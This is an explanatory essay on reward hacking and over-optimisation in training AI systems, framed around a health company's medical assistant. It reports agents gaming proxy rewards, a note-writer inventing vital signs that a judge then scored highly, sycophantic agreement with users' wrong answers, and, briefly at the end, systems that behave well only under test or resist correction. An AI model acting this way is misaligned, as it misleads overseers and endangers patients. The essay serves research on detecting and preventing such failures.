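| Task | Fault in the written reward | Behaviour it produced | PBRR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omitted the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections were low | Better |
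| Insulin for diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Poor health in return for lower spending | Better |
| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Self-driving cars blocked the slip road | About equal |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted plants that only looked watered | The agent stayed at a sprinkler | Better |

By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and it did better than each reference policy. Each round of feedback used 361, 1,521 or 6,241 comparisons, which came from pairing 19, 39 or 79 runs from one policy with the same number from the other. A simulation chose between the runs in each pair based on the true reward, with some noise. The main results average three repetitions.

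The garden task shows why learning from scratch took longer. Many of the 1,800 comparisons favored runs that visited more tomato plants. The learned reward therefore favored stepping onto any plant, so the agent stayed on one and left the rest dry. A competing repair method compared only runs from its own policy, which all headed for the sprinkler. Those comparisons favored runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction kept raising the value of that corner of the garden and the agent never explored the rest.

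PBRR's comparisons and its loss both contributed to its performance. Without the loss's second and third terms, results were worse and less stable on all four tasks. Adding those terms to the rival repair methods didn't make them as efficient as PBRR, except on the traffic task. PBRR also beat training on the written reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Such a penalty keeps the policy close to a mediocre reference, while PBRR uses the reference only for comparison.

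A repaired reward can still fail under further training. When the researchers trained new insulin policies on it for much longer than during the repair, performance eventually declined. They suggest training the final policy for about as long as the policies used to make the correction were trained.

The health company has far fewer judgements than these experiments used, but each grade can be used in many comparisons. Grading 19 runs from each policy takes 38 grades and orders all 361 pairs, apart from ties. Two rounds would use 76 of the clinicians' 100 grades, leaving 24 for a separate test. But the pairs in each round reuse the same 38 runs, so they contain much less information than 361 independent comparisons. Medical conversations also vary far more than a garden, and none of the four tasks involved a language model.

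### When to repair and when to start again

Repair has the clearest advantage when the written reward is nearly right and its worst faults show up in the trained policy's behavior. If the company's formula orders 95 of 100 pairs correctly and the other five all concern emergencies, a small correction may be enough. If it gets 45 wrong across every topic, it is hardly better than a coin toss. The correction would then have to be about as complicated as a whole new reward, but the second and third terms of the loss would restrict it. It would make more sense to rewrite the standard or learn a reward from preferences alone.

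The company also needs a useful reference policy. In the benchmarks, even a randomly initialised one worked about as well as the usual one, because its actions still provided an informative contrast. But an assistant that picked random words would produce gibberish. Clinicians would prefer the trained assistant's answers, and the written reward would usually rank them higher too, so PBRR would learn nothing. Comparing the trained assistant with an older one that gave the same false reassurance wouldn't reveal the fault either. Answers written by clinicians would be a better reference, though writing them would take some of the clinicians' time.

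Finally, the people comparing the runs must be able to judge them. A simulation can score all 5,760 steps of the insulin task exactly, but a doctor could judge them only from a summary. If the company asks users to compare answers about chest pain, they are likely to make a more dangerous mistake, preferring false reassurance to a correct warning. PBRR then treats the standard's higher score for the warning as an error and lowers it.

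The company can limit such damage by keeping some rules that feedback can't change. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (Masti, Basciani and colleagues, 2025) does this in a program that assigns COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. It replaces the hand-written cost, which covers travel and opening temporary facilities, with one learned from pairwise preferences. The rules that every patient gets a place and no facility exceeds its capacity stay fixed. A mathematical formula generated the preferences, so the demonstration can't show that people would find the new assignments fairer. The health company could still take the same approach, letting feedback change how the assistant explains a diagnosis but not the limit on missed emergencies.

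## Detecting over-optimisation and choosing what experts label

No matter how the company combines and corrects its objectives, it will train the assistant on a score that is cheaper than a clinician's grade. At some point, raising that score may stop improving the assistant. The company needs trusted labels to find that point, so it has to decide which answers its clinicians should grade and when.

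### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose an LLM judge scores good answers 0, as clinicians would, but scores dangerous answers +1 where clinicians would score them −1. If 1% of the assistant's current answers are dangerous, the judge scores the other 99% correctly, and its mean squared error is only 0.04.

Training with a KL penalty favours the policy that multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\eta f}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $f$ is the answer's score and $\eta$ is the *optimisation pressure*, which rises as the penalty falls. The assistant gives dangerous answers 36% of the time at a pressure of 4 and 97% at a pressure of 8. The judge's error is still 0.04 on the original answers, which the assistant no longer gives.

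*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to research on when learned rewards are reliable, lists a paper subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". It also notes that two rewards can be nearly equal and still have opposite effects. For example, one reward might give good answers 0.01 and bad ones −0.01, while another does the reverse. They differ by only 0.02 on any answer, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

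### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as training pushes harder on a proxy. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives the curve as

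$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, quality peaks at a divergence of about 55 and is back at its starting level by about 403. The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem.

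Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from this training than smaller ones but peaked at about the same divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so in their experiments it offered little benefit over stopping earlier.

The turning point also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

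$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to one question. With $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 5.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. So with a hundred times more data, the justified KL budget less than doubles, and the limit on the gain rises by 37%.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in results. But the accompanying theory allows only for random labelling errors, so it doesn't cover users who consistently prefer false reassurance. The company would also need trusted labels to fit the curve to its own assistant.

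Quality can start falling very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell within the first tenth of training.

| Training step, out of 476 | Proxy reward | Correct on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The first fall is a difference of only five questions and could easily be chance. But on a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

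A limit on KL divergence might not have caught this, since the logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. Such logs often give an average per token, in which case a 300-token answer would have a total divergence of about 2. A company that sets a KL limit should check whether its software reports divergence per token or per answer.

### Picking the best of many answers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* found that merely picking the answer a reward model scores highest can lower true quality. It compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer is more likely than most to be one the reward model overrates.

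*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) emphasises that the result of picking the highest-scoring answer depends more on the highest scores than on the averages. Suppose half of the answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, more than 99% of the answers scoring above 5 are incorrect. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore helps when there are only a few to choose from, but mostly selects incorrect answers when there are thousands.

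*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem that, as the number of answers grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the peak easy to find. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the peak's location from answers that have both proxy and true scores. HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the top one.

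The theorem seems to need a further condition, that quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose the only good answers are those the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, plus those in the top 0.001%. The answer with the highest proxy score is then good 93% of the time when chosen from 30 answers, about 10% of the time from 10,000, and almost always from a million. This pattern is probably rare, but it means one observed peak doesn't rule out another change of direction later.

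### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a starting policy produces before training. The proxy is *hackable* if optimising it can leave the true reward lower than under the starting policy.

The judge in the first example does not meet this definition despite its small error. Its scores vary only between good and dangerous answers, and it ranks those backwards, so its correlation with the clinicians is −1. The company should check the correlation as well as the average error. But even a high correlation allows large errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives.

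Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain from training. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting policy's, taken over what the new policy does, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and a $\chi^2$ of 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1 but also raises $\chi^2$ to 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25, so the assistant may have become worse.

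The $\chi^2$ divergence increases far more than KL when a policy makes rare answers common. In the earlier examples, raising an answer from 1% to 50% gave a KL divergence of 1.6 and gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of 24. Raising it from one in a million to 50% gave a KL divergence of 6.2 and gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 250,000. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising $\chi^2$. They would apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its choice of action, because giving a patient slightly too little insulin at every step can lead to dangerous blood sugar.

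They tested this on language-model training and on simulated tasks, including three that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to test reward repair. Higher numbers are better.

| True reward | Starting policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
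| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For the language model, the difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A company would need trusted labels to find the best strength.

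### Envelope sampling

Clinicians' grades can also correct the judge before training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers the experts should label for this purpose. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a way of sampling answers, $\rho$, and have experts label $n$ of them.
2. Use the labels to correct the judge, for instance by rewriting its rubric.
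3. Train the policy on the corrected judge.

Let $h$ be the true score, $r$ the corrected judge's score, and $\pi_f$ the policy that results from training on a score $f$. $J$ is a policy's average true score minus its KL charge. The regret of training on the corrected judge instead of the true score satisfies

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\max_{x,\,t}\frac{\pi_{r_t}(x)}{\rho(x)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

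where $r_t$ is any blend of $r$ and $h$. The last factor measures how much the corrected judge's error varies across the kinds of answers that experts labelled. An error that raises every score equally has no effect, since it doesn't change which answers training favours.

The middle factor, called *coverage*, is large when training makes the assistant often give an answer that the experts almost never saw. If the trained assistant gives some answer half the time and the sampling method produces it once in 10,000 answers, the factor is at least 5,000. Even a tiny measured error could then allow a large regret.

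To keep coverage low, the company would sample the answers the trained policy might give, but it doesn't yet know what that policy will be. *Envelope sampling* takes, for each answer, the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give it, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. For example, two plausible policies might give three answers probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The highest values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so the envelope samples the answers 47%, 47% and 6% of the time. Neither policy is then more than 1.7 times as likely as the envelope to give any answer. If the company sampled from the first policy alone, the second policy would be eight times as likely as the first to give the second answer.

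The company first trains a disposable copy of the assistant on the uncorrected judge to reveal the answers that the judge overrates. The copy writes answers, and a program is more likely to keep those that the copy was less likely to write. This helps find mistakes in the judge that the copy has not yet learned to exploit.

Strong optimisation pressure can make this filtering impractical. In some simulations, the program would have had to draw more than 200,000 answers for each one it kept. The alternative is to train the copy further with a bonus for unlikely answers. This worked in small simulations, but nobody has yet shown a practical version for language models.

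### A hundred rare mistakes

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case with one good answer and $K$ bad ones that the judge overrates. The bad answers have a total probability of $\epsilon$ before training, shared equally, and each expert label corrects the judge on only the answer it covers. If training pushes hard enough to exploit the judge's errors, envelope sampling finds every bad answer with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

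$$n \ge 2(K+1)\log(K/\delta)$$

With 100 bad answers and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,540 labels. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, sampling from the untrained assistant produces any particular bad answer once in 10,000 labels. The theorem shows that this method still fails, with at least 95% probability, at

$$\frac{K}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{K}{8\log(1/\delta)} \approx 7{,}100$$

labels. Failure here means that at least 12 bad answers remain unlabelled. If the judge gives them +1 and the pressure is 10, the trained assistant gives bad answers at least 96% of the time. Finding all 100 by ordinary sampling would take about 52,000 labels on average.

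The company's 100 grades are too few for either method in this case. But real mistakes often have a common cause, so one label can lead to a correction that covers many answers.

### Clinical notes and flattery

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with a small language model that turned transcripts of medical appointments into notes. The judge rewarded complete notes that included vital signs such as blood pressure. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the model invented a full set of numbers and the judge gave the note full marks.

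GPT-5.6 Terra acted as the expert and labelled just eight notes, which another model used to rewrite the judge's rubric. The researchers then trained the note-writer for 128 updates and averaged the results over three runs.

| | Before training | Eight ordinary notes | Eight envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, according to the expert | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
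| Original judge's completeness score | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge gave its highest score to the worst of the three models. Envelope sampling prevented this harm, but the rise in quality from 0.651 to 0.658 could be due to chance. After 32 updates, the two trained models were about equally good, so a check that early would have found no difference.

The second experiment used 58 trivia questions. In each, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising it against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary labels left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels brought it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for each of the 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

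The comparison of sampling methods is clean, but the researchers built the judge to favour flattery, allowed only two answers to each question and calculated the effect of training exactly. In the clinical experiment, the expert was another language model, not a doctor.

### Conditions for using the envelope

The method assumes that both the true score and the corrected judge stay within a set distance of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify this. The sample may also contain no examples of a kind of answer the judge is badly wrong about, if neither the original assistant nor the disposable copy tends to give such answers. The regret limit also assumes that training produces exactly the policy the formula predicts, which real training only approximates.

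Simply labelling the disposable copy's answers, without reweighting, may work about as well as the envelope. In the clinical experiment, this gave a quality of 0.680 after 64 updates, compared with 0.666 for the envelope and 0.589 for ordinary notes. The difference between the first two could be chance. The envelope did much better in simulations where the judge overrated some bad answers far more than others, because the copy concentrated on the most overrated one and rarely produced the rest.

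The health company could start with the copy's answers, since they are easy to produce, and add some to which the copy assigns low probability. It should also include ordinary answers, because the judge may score some good answers too low, and training would then make those answers rarer.

### Feedback in words

An expert who writes "this note invents a blood pressure reading" tells the company more than one who gives the note 0.5. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much written feedback can reduce the number of expert judgements needed. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with stronger Claude models as the experts. A weaker model scored most of the outputs, and the researchers repeatedly updated it with the experts' written feedback.

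The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. Training directly on the experts' scores, which takes on the order of 100,000 judgements, counts as 100%.

| How the scoring model used the feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a rubric in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
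| As training data, smaller amounts | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| As training data, larger amounts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where the scoring model was already fairly good without them. Written feedback without scores worked as well as feedback with scores. A scoring model trained only on the experts' scores was much easier to exploit, and quality began to fall within 200 steps of every update.

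Even with fifty times fewer judgements, the study used about 3,000, which is 30 times as many as the health company has. It covered two tasks, ran each method only once or twice, and involved no human experts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Ye and Benton also tried sending the experts the outputs on which the scoring model was least consistent or disagreed with them most, but this worked no better than choosing outputs at random. However, they drew those outputs from the current policy, whereas envelope sampling is meant to find answers that further training would make common.

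### A stopping procedure

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened, so the company should save versions of its assistant and be ready to return to one. It can decide when to do so as follows:

1. **Set aside trusted questions.** The company must not use them to train the assistant, correct the judge or choose weights. Some should be emergencies.
2. **Save versions at several training strengths.** For example, it could save one before training and others after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. The legal model's early decline is a reason to start checking soon.
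3. **Have clinicians grade the versions.** They should see answers to the same questions in mixed order, without knowing which version wrote them.
4. **Apply a rule written before training.** The rule should specify how large a fall stops the run, which failures stop it immediately and which version the company will then use.
5. **Test the chosen version on new questions.** A version that looks best may partly have been lucky.

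The rule should be written down because people easily explain away a bad result when other numbers look good, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. Ye and Benton checked about 100 expert judgements every 50 steps and updated the scoring model if the experts' average had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check. A company should instead compare each version with the best one so far, because otherwise quality could fall slightly at every check without triggering the rule.

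With 100 grades, the health company could use 10 to correct its judge and 90 to grade the same 30 questions at each of three training strengths. If grades have a standard deviation of 1 and two versions' grades for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two versions' average grades has a standard error of 0.18.

| Stop if the average grade falls by | Chance of stopping when quality hasn't changed | Chance of stopping when quality has fallen by 0.3 |
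|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 16% | 74% |
| Two standard errors | 2% | 36% |

The stricter threshold of one standard error seems better here, because stopping too late could harm patients, while the company would only lose some improvement by stopping too early. But this plan leaves no grades for the final test, and the best-looking of three equally good versions would appear about 0.1 points better than it is. Thirty questions also can't rule out rare dangers, since even a perfect record on 30 emergencies would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

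Between clinician checks, the company can watch for warning signs that are easier to measure, such as longer answers or a growing difference between two judges. When Yang and colleagues trained on medical rubrics, the difference between the training judge and a stronger one grew from 29 to 44 percentage points as quality declined. Such a sign is a good reason to ask clinicians for an extra check, but the usual checks are still needed when no sign appears, because both judges may make the same error.

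### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error. According to the mathematical results they cite, the outcome depends on which of the two has more extreme values. If the error does, the policies with the highest proxy scores will mostly be the ones with the largest errors, like the incorrect answers that scored above 5 in the earlier example. They argue that nobody can know which case applies, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation and leave a safety margin.

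They are largely right that the turning point is hard to predict in advance. Ordinary answers contain little information about extreme ones, and Ye and Benton found that the turning point varied a lot between training runs, so even a previous run is only a rough guide. Their view that harm is the likely default has weaker support, because the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

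But people can often judge a single answer against a goal they can't write as a formula. Clinicians who can't define good medical advice this way can still recognise that an answer missed a heart attack. A company can therefore discover that it has passed the turning point and go back to a saved version. Going back is enough if the assistant has only answered test questions since then, because no patient has followed its advice.

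Developers would have to stop training well before any measured decline if a system can do lasting damage during training, behaves well only when it recognises a test, or produces work that experts can't judge. Maier and colleagues worry mainly about such systems, which might resist correction. They also suggest restricting a model's capacity, but smaller policies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues over-optimised about as much as larger ones, so a smaller model would still need a limit on its training.
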